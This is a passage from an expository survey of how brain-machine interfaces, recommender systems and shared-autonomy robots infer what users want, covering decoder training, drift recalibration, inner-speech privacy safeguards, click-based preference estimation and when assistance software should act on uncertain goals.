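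Turning the velocity corrects its direction but keeps the decoder's estimate of speed, which may be poor early in training, when the decoder is poor. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* (Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena, 2016) estimated both direction and speed by modeling the brain as a controller that tries to reach the target, stop there and save effort. In this model the intended command is u = −L(x − x*), where x is the cursor's current position and velocity, x* is the target position with zero velocity, and L is a matrix computed from the costs of distance, speed and effort. The command therefore depends on how far the cursor is from the target and how fast it is moving. In one monkey, decoders trained on these estimates performed better than decoders trained on turned velocities.

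### Decoder training as imitation learning

Merel and colleagues showed that ReFIT and its relatives are forms of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. Recordings of an expert rarely show how to recover from mistakes. A good driver, for example, rarely drifts out of the lane, so a car trained on that driver's journeys gets few examples of how to return to it. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, addresses this by letting the learner act and collecting the expert's answers for the situations its mistakes lead to.

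For a BMI, the expert is the oracle, the model that stands in for the user's intention. The user makes a reach with the current decoder, and at each moment the computer stores the neural activity along with the movement the oracle would have chosen from there. It then refits the decoder to all the data collected so far, and the user makes another reach. At first the cursor can follow a blend, β × oracle + (1 − β) × decoder, which spares the user some frustration. The trainer lowers β until the decoder has full control. ReFIT amounts to a single round of this procedure, with a straight line to the target as the oracle.

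The alternative is reinforcement learning, which usually rewards the decoder when the cursor reaches the target. An oracle supplies a label at every moment of the reach, so the decoder should learn much faster if the labels are good.

Merel and colleagues used the theory of imitation learning to compare ways of updating the decoder. They measured regret, the extra error over K reaches compared with using the best fixed decoder from the start. Refitting to all past data gives regret that grows no faster than log K, so the average regret per reach falls towards zero. A moving average that gradually discards old data can have regret proportional to K, which leaves a persistent error. This comparison assumes that the neurons' behaviour stays the same; if it changes, discarding old data can help.

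The theory also extends the method beyond cursors. An arm can reach the same point with many combinations of joint angles, so "turn the velocity towards the target" no longer defines one movement. Merel and colleagues used optimal-control software to calculate the oracle's movement for a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles. The decoder learned to decode shoulder and elbow movements quickly and those of the less important finger joints more slowly. But the simulated neurons encoded intended movements from the same oracle that labelled the training data, so the labels in this test were always right.

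They then made the labels wrong in several ways, again in simulation:

- Random variation in the user's intention made performance decline gradually.
- When the intended direction always differed from the oracle's by the same rotation, the decoder learned to undo the rotation. The cursor moved as the oracle prescribed, and the decoded movement continued to differ from the intended one.
- When the user meant to approach the target along an arc, the decoder learned a compromise that corrected too little far from the target and too much close to it. With an initial angle of 45°, control was noticeably worse but still good enough for the task.

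In all of these cases the oracle had the correct target. Suppose instead that the target is on the right but the user has decided to go up. Relabelling then stores the neural activity for "up" as an example of "right". A few such mistakes add noise, but if they recur in the same pattern, the decoder learns to move right when the user wants to go up. The training error would not reveal this, because it measures how far the decoder's output is from the oracle's, not from what the user intended.

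When the oracle is poor, Merel and colleagues suggest combining its labels with a reward for reaching targets. This reward could correct a bad assumption about the path but not a wrong target, because the decoder would be rewarded for reaching that target.

### Learning from backspaces

A person who is typing can supply better evidence by deleting a wrong word. X2T, the typing system of Gao and colleagues, learns from these deletions. It sits on top of an existing "default" interface, which turns an input x, such as an image of the user's eyes, into a probability for each possible action u, such as typing a particular word. If the user backspaces, X2T records a reward of 0, and otherwise a reward of 1. A neural network learns to predict the reward from the input and the action, and X2T combines its prediction with the default interface's probability:

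π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) × π̄(u | x)

The first factor is the predicted chance that the user will accept the action, and the second is the default interface's probability for it. The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. With two possible words, the calculation might look like this:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Default interface's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
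| Predicted chance of acceptance | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| X2T's probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The default interface gives word A a higher probability than word B, but users have often deleted A after inputs like this one, so X2T makes B more likely. It then picks a word at random using the adjusted probabilities. Because it still sometimes types A, it continues to collect evidence about both words.

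In the main study, 12 people selected words by looking at one of eight buttons while a webcam recorded their eyes. The default interface, calibrated once at the start, became less accurate during the session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed. X2T started at the same accuracy and maintained it. It improved results for 10 of the 12 people, with smaller gains for those whose default interface already worked well. Participants gave correct feedback in 98.6% of interactions, either deleting a wrong word or leaving a right one alone.

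Gao and colleagues also tested whether the participants had adapted to X2T. They trained and tested X2T on the eye images that each person had produced with the default interface, and generated the backspaces automatically. X2T did much worse on these images than on the ones people had produced while using it, which suggests that people had changed how they looked at the buttons.

Perhaps they had become easier for any interface to read. But Gao and colleagues point out that the default interface did worse than X2T on images people produced while using X2T, and they conclude that people had adapted to X2T specifically. This second comparison is weaker because X2T kept learning during the session and the default interface did not, so X2T might have done better even if nobody had adapted to it specifically.

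X2T can become highly specific to one person. In a test on stored handwriting from 60 people, a version trained on one person's letters recognised 99.5% of that person's letters but only 3.3% of another person's.

Gao and colleagues also ran a pilot with one person who had 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. X2T learned from 2,913 earlier selections and their backspaces, then chose the intended action in 60.7% of 300 new attempts. The default interface, tested afterwards on the same recordings, did so in 46.3%. The default interface never chose the button at the top of the screen, which X2T chose in 70.2% of the attempts where the person intended it.

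The default had learned from older data than X2T, and the recordings came from a session in which the person was responding to X2T. Some of the difference may therefore come from X2T's fresher data and the person's adaptation to X2T. Fresher data is still an advantage for a user if it comes from ordinary typing and requires no new calibration.

X2T requires users to backspace independently of the interface, which many people with implants do not do. The three tablet users in Nuyujukian and colleagues' study used the decoded cursor to click the backspace key, which made up 4.2%, 9.8% and 19.2% of their selections while typing. If a system like X2T learned from those clicks, a misread click could delete a correct word and teach the system that the word had been wrong. A user who gave up on hitting backspace would teach it that a wrong word had been right. Gao and colleagues propose detecting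 the user's disapproval from facial expressions or brain activity, but the detector would also need training and could be wrong.

People also delete words because they have changed their minds. The experiments ruled this out by telling participants what to type. In everyday use, a backspace can reflect either an interface error or a change of mind. The clicks that recommenders learn from are similarly ambiguous, because they depend on both the interface and the user.

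### Drift, and recalibration during use

The default gaze interface got worse within one session. Implants have the same problem over days and weeks, because electrodes shift slightly, devices degrade and neurons change how they respond. Wilson and colleagues measured this in 73 sessions over five years with T5, one of the three people in the tablet study. T5 had 192 electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex.

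One kind of change in neural signals is a shift in a neuron's average firing rate, which makes the decoder add a constant push to the cursor. After one to two weeks, the typical push was 79% as strong as the signal participant T5 produced when steering hard towards a distant target, which made control almost impossible. Software can remove the push by updating its estimates of the average firing rates.

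The direction for which each neuron fires most also changes, and new averages cannot correct for that. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the weights of the decoders that fitted best at different times. An angle of 0° means that two decoders weight the neurons in the same way, and 90° means that they have nothing in common. The angle was about 41° within a session and 71° after one to two weeks.

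The usual remedy is to repeat the calibration task, during which the person cannot use the device for anything else. One way to avoid this is to find patterns of neural activity that persist across days and use them to realign new recordings with old ones, so that the old decoder still works. Wilson and colleagues instead infer where the user was probably trying to move the cursor during ordinary use. For example, a cursor that moves steadily towards one corner of the screen suggests a target there, even if the user never clicks.

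The method uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observations. The unseen state is the user's target, and the observations are the cursor's positions and decoded velocities, plus clicks where available. The model calculates the most likely sequence of targets and the probability of each target at each moment. The software then retrains the decoder as if the inferred targets were the real ones, giving more weight to moments when the inferred target is more probable. This can still train the decoder on the wrong goal, since every label depends on an inferred target, but the weighting reduces the influence of less certain inferences.

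The method is also somewhat circular, because the cursor movements used to repair the decoder come from the decoder itself. It can work only while the decoder still sends the cursor roughly where the user wants. When Wilson and colleagues tested single updates on pairs of sessions, their method did about as well as the realignment methods, and all of them failed if too much time separated the sessions.

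Frequent small updates worked better. In simulations covering two months, errors from repeated realignment accumulated until control broke down, while repeated target inference continued to work. T5 then controlled a cursor for a month without retraining on known targets. The method also performed well on recordings of a second participant, T11, using a home computer for email and browsing, although the researchers tested it only after the recordings were made.

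Card and colleagues note that people with electrodes on the surface of the brain had used BMIs independently at home before T15, but those systems decoded clicks, which made communication slower. T15's long use at home shows that someone can rely on electrodes inside the brain every day despite drift, even for speech, though he is only one person.

Recalibration cannot recover signals that an implant has stopped detecting. Kao, Ryu and Shenoy (2017), in *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, simulated this loss by switching off about 60% of the electrodes in two monkeys. They interpreted the remaining signals using a model, fitted at least two years earlier, of how activity across the whole set of neurons changes from one moment to the next. One monkey reached 19.4 targets a minute with the old model and 6.0 with a comparable decoder that used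 only the remaining signals. The other reached 13.9 and 8.0. The old model recovered only part of the lost performance, 46% in one animal and 22% in the other. Some old data is therefore worth keeping even after the relation between single neurons and movement has changed.

### Words the user did not mean to send

Speech decoders have to infer whether a person intends to speak and which words they have in mind. Most require the user to try to speak, which is tiring for people with severe paralysis. A decoder for inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, would take less effort but might also transmit private thoughts. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues studied both possibilities in four people with implants, including T15, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (*Cell*, 2025).

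One study found that inner speech produces a weaker version of the neural pattern for attempted speech. In one participant, T12, a simple classifier told seven words apart with 97.9% accuracy when she tried to say them aloud and 72.6% when she imagined saying them (guessing would give 14.3%). Three participants also imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder transcribed them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%.

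A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also read some inner speech, so the risk isn't limited to devices built to read it. But in these tests, the researchers had told participants which sentences to imagine. To test whether an implant could pick up unprompted words, they gave T12 a memory task. She saw three arrows, remembered them, and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could decode the arrows from a speech area of her brain, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. When she saw only one arrow, or three connected lines that were easier to remember as a picture, they could not decode the directions from that area.

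In another task, participants T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen. The researchers had not told them to count in words, yet the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial. When participants thought about open questions, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The implants therefore picked up fragments of private speech in tasks that encouraged people to use words, but did not produce an intelligible record of free thought.

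Kunz and colleagues tested a different safeguard for each type of decoder. For the decoder of attempted speech, they added examples of inner speech to the training data and labelled them as silence. The decoder could learn the distinction because trying to say a word and only imagining saying it produce different neural activity. In tests on recordings, this training prevented the decoder from transcribing inner speech without harming its performance on attempted speech. The researchers have not yet tried it in real time.

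A decoder that people use by imagining words would not work if it labelled inner speech as silence, so the researchers added a keyword that the user has to imagine before the system will transcribe anything. In real-time tests with T12, the system correctly recognised whether she had used the keyword 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

The keyword lets the user decide when transcription starts, which better word recognition could not do. But the user must give the keyword through the implant, so it is not independent in the way that X2T requires a backspace to be. If the system detects a keyword the user did not intend, it can unlock and transmit the private speech that the lock is meant to protect.

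## Inferring preferences from clicks, ratings and brain responses

Nobody marks the right video on a YouTube home page the way researchers mark T15's target, so recommender designers treat the clicks, ratings and viewing times they can record as signs of what users value. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference because it takes people's choices as evidence of what they want.

### From behaviour to an estimate of value

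Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a number wherever a user has rated or clicked something. Almost all of it is empty. A common way to fill the gaps is to give every user a vector u and every item a vector x, both lists of numbers, and to predict the item's value to the user from their product:

v = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the products come close to the recorded entries. Suppose each vector has two numbers, which turn out to correspond to craft and comedy. Real vectors are longer, and their entries seldom have such clear meanings. If the woodworker's vector is (2, 0.5), the predicted value is 2 for a joinery video with the vector (1, 0) and 0.5 for a comedy sketch with the vector (0, 1). The woodworker need not have seen either video, because the videos' numbers can come from other people's behaviour.

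People do not always pick the item they value most, so the system also needs a choice model, which links values to the probability of a click. The standard one is the logit:

P(i | s) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The sum runs over every item j in the slate s, plus the option of clicking nothing, which has a value of 0. If the slate holds only the joinery video and the comedy sketch, the woodworker clicks the first with probability 0.74, the second with probability 0.16, and neither with probability 0.10.

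To estimate values from clicks, the system uses the formula in reverse. The difference in value between two items is the logarithm of the ratio of their click probabilities, here ln(0.74 / 0.16), or about 1.5. With only two options, the logit becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train language models on people's choices between two answers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) points out that such training assumes people's preferences are consistent.

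The logit model allows for random lapses, but it treats every systematic influence on clicks as value. If a misleading thumbnail doubles the odds that people click a video, the video's estimated value rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, just as it would if the odds had doubled because people liked the video more.

### What clicks leave out

An item's position on the page also affects how many clicks it gets. Suppose 90% of users notice the item at the top of a list and 10% of those click it, while 30% notice the fifth item and 20% of those click it. The top item gets 9 clicks per 100 showings and the fifth gets 6, although people who notice the fifth are twice as likely to want it. A company can correct for this by dividing clicks by the chance that users noticed the item. It can estimate that chance by occasionally swapping items' positions at random, though this shows some people a worse order.

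The correction fails if a high position also makes people think better of an item. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated those posts, along with some they had not picked, for relevance, trustworthiness and quality. Unlike a click log, such ratings provide evidence about items that people passed over.

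The items a recommender has shown can also give a false picture of those it never showed. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of posts with each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality. If a feed shows only posts that are high on at least one of the two, every low-engagement post people see is of high quality, but only half of the high-engagement posts are. Engagement then appears to go with lower quality, though the two are unrelated in the full collection. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Many participants still believed, based on other evidence, that engagement and quality often conflict.

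Even an accurate record of what people noticed and clicked would not reveal why they clicked. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, note that people click by mistake, out of curiosity, or because something is outrageous. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 showings | 8 | 5 |
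| Share of clickers who value the item | 25% | 80% |
| Valued views per 100 showings | 2 | 4 |

A recommender trained on clicks ranks A first, although B produces twice as many valued views. More click data would not help, because it would only make the click figures (8 for A and 5 for B) more precise.

### Impulses the user would not endorse

Sometimes people click deliberately and still wish they hadn't. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a guest who empties a bowl of crisps at a party. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

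Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the real ones. The user looks at a stream of items. Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, for as long as system 2 remains interested, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. With probability p, the item also appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The user can therefore keep scrolling after system 2 has had enough. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

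- Items per session: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net value to system 2: (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the period when system 2 is interested and the second covers the period when only system 1 keeps the user there. The second term adds to the length of the session but subtracts from its value. With W = 1, some invented cases look like this:

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items per session | Net value |
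|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder to stop, but also better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |

A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third. Making everything easy to put down would not solve the problem either, since the last row is better for the user than the first. If the platform keeps raising p in the third case, sessions grow to 10 items, where the user gains nothing overall. Beyond that, the user's system 2 decides not to visit, and engagement drops straight to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

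The platform in this model tries to make users happy and fails only because it misreads them, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Return visits are better evidence than session length because system 2 decides whether to come back, but users still return when they gain almost nothing from a visit. The model also assumes that users can foresee how much they will benefit overall, and it does not show how often real feeds, like crisps, keep people consuming more than they want to.

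Users could try to teach the algorithm by resisting items they would later regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models this as a game in which users commit to a way of behaving and the algorithm responds. This works only if the user's system 2 (deliberate thinking) looks far enough ahead, so the people with the least self-control have the most trouble correcting their feeds. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot reveal second-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer, such as wishing one were not drawn to clickbait), so a recommender can hardly learn them without asking users.

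### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that hid the page while recording the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

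The chronological list matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may be what they asked for. The audit measured what the ranking added to that choice, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets:

| Outcome | Engagement-based minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
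| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Yet users said it was barely better than a list sorted by time, and worse for politics. This could be because engagement partly reflects impulse, or because people understate in surveys how much they like political quarrels.

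Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed avoided most of this one-sidedness. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement-based ranking. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

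*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of the personal values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model labelled the posts in their feeds for 19 values, such as tradition and caring. The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order of those in the posts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

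Replies may explain part of this. Users tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that didn't match theirs, presumably because people reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply can bring more posts like the one that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

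### Surveys and value labels

The simplest fix for items A and B is to survey a random sample of the people who clicked. The system could estimate the 25% and the 80% from their answers and multiply each by the click rate. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single items, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive" across recommenders generally.

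Surveys interrupt people, so companies ask few questions and train a model to predict the missing answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Workshop participants found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?", and that they rarely choose a score below 4 on a five-point scale.

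A company can also choose a survey question to get the answers it wants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Such a survey may do some good, but it is weak evidence of what each user wants to see.

Another repair is to score the posts themselves. Stray and colleagues define "values" as what people consider important in life, and describe how a company can turn one, such as political diversity in the news, into something a recommender can use. Typically, people label examples, a classifier learns to imitate the labels, and the ranking formula gives the classifier's score some weight. YouTube used this method to lower the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months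 it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group, so a three-week test would have been misleading.

Language models have made once-expensive labels cheap. Milli and colleagues repeated their analysis with labels from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and got broadly the same results as with readers' own judgements, even though GPT-4 saw no images or linked pages.

A quality label usually gives a post the same score for every viewer, even though a diet video may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Someone also has to decide which values count and how to trade them off, and users seldom take part. Stray and colleagues note, for instance, that free expression can conflict with safety, and privacy with usefulness.

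### Controls and requests in plain language

Buttons such as "not interested" let users correct a feed, much as backspaces correct a typing interface, but few people press them. On most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any control other than "follow". Defaults explain some of this. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default, so neither figure reliably measures how many people wanted to see like counts.

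Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it used the negative reactions to predict dislikes, scores on its "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. However, organised groups can use the same buttons to bury posts they oppose. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, can raise satisfaction.

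Buttons also limit what users can ask for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let them type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". The system adds a term to the usual ranking score:

score = engagement score + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v(u, i, r) is the predicted satisfaction of user u with item i, given the request r, and w sets how much the request counts. Having a language model score every item against every request would be far too slow for a large catalogue, so the researchers had one score 220,000 simulated examples and trained two smaller models to approximate its scores. One turns the user and request into a vector, the other turns each item into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the approximate score. The item vectors can be computed in advance, so a new request needs only one new vector.

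In one study, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, rated the system 5.4 out of 7 for control and 5.7 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 and 4.9 for ordinary filters. They marked about as many films as interesting with each. However, the system learned from a language model's predictions of what would satisfy people, and film enthusiasts may be unusually good at describing what they like.

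An interview can bring out preferences that people leave out when they first describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one from their first description. People who received similar instructions but no interviewer were split almost evenly. The interview takes time, and it records what someone wants that day, but preferences change.

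*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that continuously asks YouTube Shorts viewers about their preferences. It puts small questions in the short-video feed and suggests new preferences based on what the person watches. In a 10-day study of 15 people, those who received the prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to remember to do it. Videos that people wanted made up 49.3% of feeds in the prompted group and 20.3% in the other group.

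The suggestions may, however, give people ideas they didn't already have. Compass also steers YouTube by simulating the user's behaviour, so YouTube's records no longer show only what that person did. *PILOT* (2025) is more cautious. Its language model helps users say what they want but never ranks posts. Users can also inspect the stored preferences behind the ranking, and those who do can find misunderstandings more easily.

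### Preferences read from the scalp

Davis and colleagues, at the universities of Helsinki and Copenhagen, tried to infer preferences without relying on clicks or questions. They showed 31 people 240 computer-generated faces, one every half second, while recording an EEG from 32 scalp electrodes. Participants made a mental note whenever they found a face attractive. After each of three blocks, they clicked on the faces they had liked, which gave every face a rating from 0 to 3.

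Voltage over the back of the head, 350 to 500 milliseconds after a face appeared, tended to be higher for faces with higher ratings. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each person to predict their ratings from their recordings. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.41, against 0.53 for random guesses, and it beat chance for 27 of the 31 people. They then put the predicted ratings into a table of users and items like the one described above and filled gaps using other people's predicted ratings. The error fell to 0.29, and the predictions beat chance for everyone. The results were close to those from a table of people's actual ratings.

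Brain recordings can therefore carry enough information about preference to support recommendations, at least for faces. Davis and colleagues also present EEG as a way to reach users' "real" preferences, but their experiment cannot establish that because they trained and scored the system on what participants said they liked. Wherever the recording and the answer disagreed, the recording counted as wrong, so it could at best match the stated answer.

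The mental notes may also have strengthened the signal. According to the paper, this brain response grows when people count or look out for particular images. The instructions required participants to spot targets, so some of the signal may come from doing that and might be weaker in someone idly scrolling. In that respect, the task resembles a BMI experiment more than everyday browsing.

Another problem is that the system used less than a second of brain activity after each face appeared. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that quick reactions and considered preferences can conflict, a response this fast seems more likely to reflect a quick reaction. It might predict clicks very well and still lead to the same regrets. To show that a brain response is a better guide than a stated answer, researchers would need to find that it better predicts a third measure, such as whether people were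 still glad of a choice a week later.

For now, an EEG is best treated as a different noisy signal. It avoids slips of the mouse and some effects of survey wording, but it gives no direct information about items a person never saw, and the system still needs ratings to learn from. It could also supplement the other signals, as Moshfeghi and Mcguire proposed. Combining two noisy measurements, as a Kalman filter does, reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. If clicks and brain responses both favour whatever grabs the most attention, combining them will make the system's estimate more certain without correcting that bias.

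Davis and colleagues also warn that EEG data can identify individuals and reveal some disorders, and that a company could use it to target people prone to addiction. Anyone wearing the electrodes gives a response just by looking, whereas a user can choose not to answer a survey or click on a video.

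## How much to help when the user's goal is uncertain

A system that has estimated what a person wants still has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on. Suppose someone uses a BMI to move a cursor to one of two targets, left or right. The decoder reads each attempt correctly 70% of the time, and assistance software can take over and finish the movement. If the software goes to the target the person wants, it saves them 2 seconds. If it goes to the other target, it delays them by 8 seconds, because they have to stop the cursor and bring it back.

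Let p be the probability that the software has the correct target. If correct help saves 2 seconds and wrong help loses 8, helping saves an average of 2p − 8(1 − p) = 10p − 8 seconds, so it saves time on average only when p is above 80%. More generally, the threshold is C / (C + S), where C is the loss from wrong help and S is the saving from correct help. A single reading from this decoder gives a p of 70%, so software that acted on it immediately would slow the person down by an average of one second each time.

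### Evidence and priors

Further readings improve the estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the improvement. The decoder is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to read "left" when the person wants left as when they want right. Each "left" reading therefore multiplies the odds of left by 2.33, and each "right" reading divides them by the same number. The result also depends on the prior, which is the probability the software starts with:

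| "Left" readings in a row | Probability of left, from even odds | Probability of left, starting 90% sure of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 88.5% |

Two "left" readings are enough to justify help if the odds start even, though the average saving at that point is only 0.45 seconds. A third "left" reading would raise the saving to 1.27 seconds, but the person needs time to produce it. Helping beats doing nothing above the 80% threshold, but the best moment to help may come later.

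The last column might describe someone who chose the right-hand target in nine of their last ten attempts. If they keep choosing it nine times in ten, the prior will save them time overall. But 90% is above the threshold, so the software moves the cursor to the right before the person has done anything. If they want left, one "left" reading lowers the probability of right to 79.4%, which is just low enough to stop the unwanted help. They then need four more "left" readings before the software helps them go left.

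In practice they need more attempts than that, because the decoder misreads 30% of them and each misreading cancels a correct reading. "Left" readings take 12.5 attempts on average to lead by five, compared with 5 attempts to lead by two. The prior outweighs the person's signals exactly when they want something unusual for them.

A prior of zero is worse still. If the person wants a third target that the designer left out, its probability stays at zero after any number of readings, and the software interprets every attempt as a choice between the other two. The calculation also assumes that the decoder's errors are independent. If the electrodes have shifted so that the decoder now reads attempts to go right as "left", five "left" readings repeat the same error, and 98.6% is far too high.

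### Helping before the goal is clear

In shared autonomy, the user's input and an AI system's own decisions together determine the action. The usual design is to predict one goal and help with it once its probability passes a threshold, as in the cursor example. This works well with a few widely spaced goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this design on a harder task, in which people used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards one of several bites of food on a plate. The system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its threshold and helped only 31% of the time, because the person's steering was consistent with more than one bite until late in the movement.

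A common variant blends the user's command with the robot's, giving the robot more weight as its confidence grows. But this method includes no check that the blended command is sensible. If a person steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into the vase.

Javdani and colleagues' alternative starts from the observation that some actions are useful whatever the goal is. Suppose the two targets are 6 cm apart and the cursor is 4 cm below their midpoint, so each target is 5 cm away. Moving the cursor straight up to the midpoint brings it within 3 cm of both. The software can therefore save the person 2 cm of steering even when both targets are equally likely. Once the cursor reaches the midpoint, the software can no longer help with both goals at once, because moving towards one target moves the cursor away from the other.

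Their system treats the goal as a hidden part of the situation and picks the action a that minimises

Σ P(g) × Q(x, a; g)

The sum runs over every possible goal g. P(g) is the current probability of g, and Q(x, a; g) is the total remaining cost of reaching g if the system takes action a from position x. An exact solution would also count the value of learning more about the goal, but that takes too much computation. The researchers use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which calculates later costs as if the system will learn the goal after this step. The system therefore never works against the user merely to see how they react.

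With this method, people picked up objects and reached the food faster and with less joystick input than with a predict-then-act system. They preferred the new method for the feeding task but showed no clear preference in the simpler grasping task. When a person and a robot wrapped gifts together, the new method reduced idle time and collisions, but predict-then-act sometimes finished sooner because it could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a goal.

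The formula's result depends on what the designer chooses to penalize. If the designer counts only distance, the software at the midpoint will drift left as soon as left is 51% likely, because a centimetre in the wrong direction adds no more distance than a centimetre in the correct direction removes. The designer has to include the 8 seconds to get the 80% threshold back. The method also needs a list of goals and a model of how people act when they pursue each one. Javdani and colleagues also assume that the person's goal stays fixed and that help does not change how they act.

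*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a system that doesn't need a list of possible goals. It learns from many attempts how much reward to expect from each action, given the situation and the user's control inputs. Part of the reward is general, such as a penalty for crashing. The rest comes from the user, who may only have to indicate at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. Without explicitly identifying a goal, the system learns which responses to the user's control inputs tend to precede success in a given situation.

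Reddy and colleagues have such a system discard the actions whose expected reward falls below a threshold and carry out whichever of the rest is closest to the user's command. The system doesn't always take the action with the highest expected reward because people steer by watching what their own commands do, and their commands get worse if the machine keeps overriding them. Suppose a pilot pushes hard left, which has an expected reward of 2, while slight left has 7, straight ahead 9 and right 8. With a threshold of 6, the system goes slightly left. The user can change the threshold to get more or less help.

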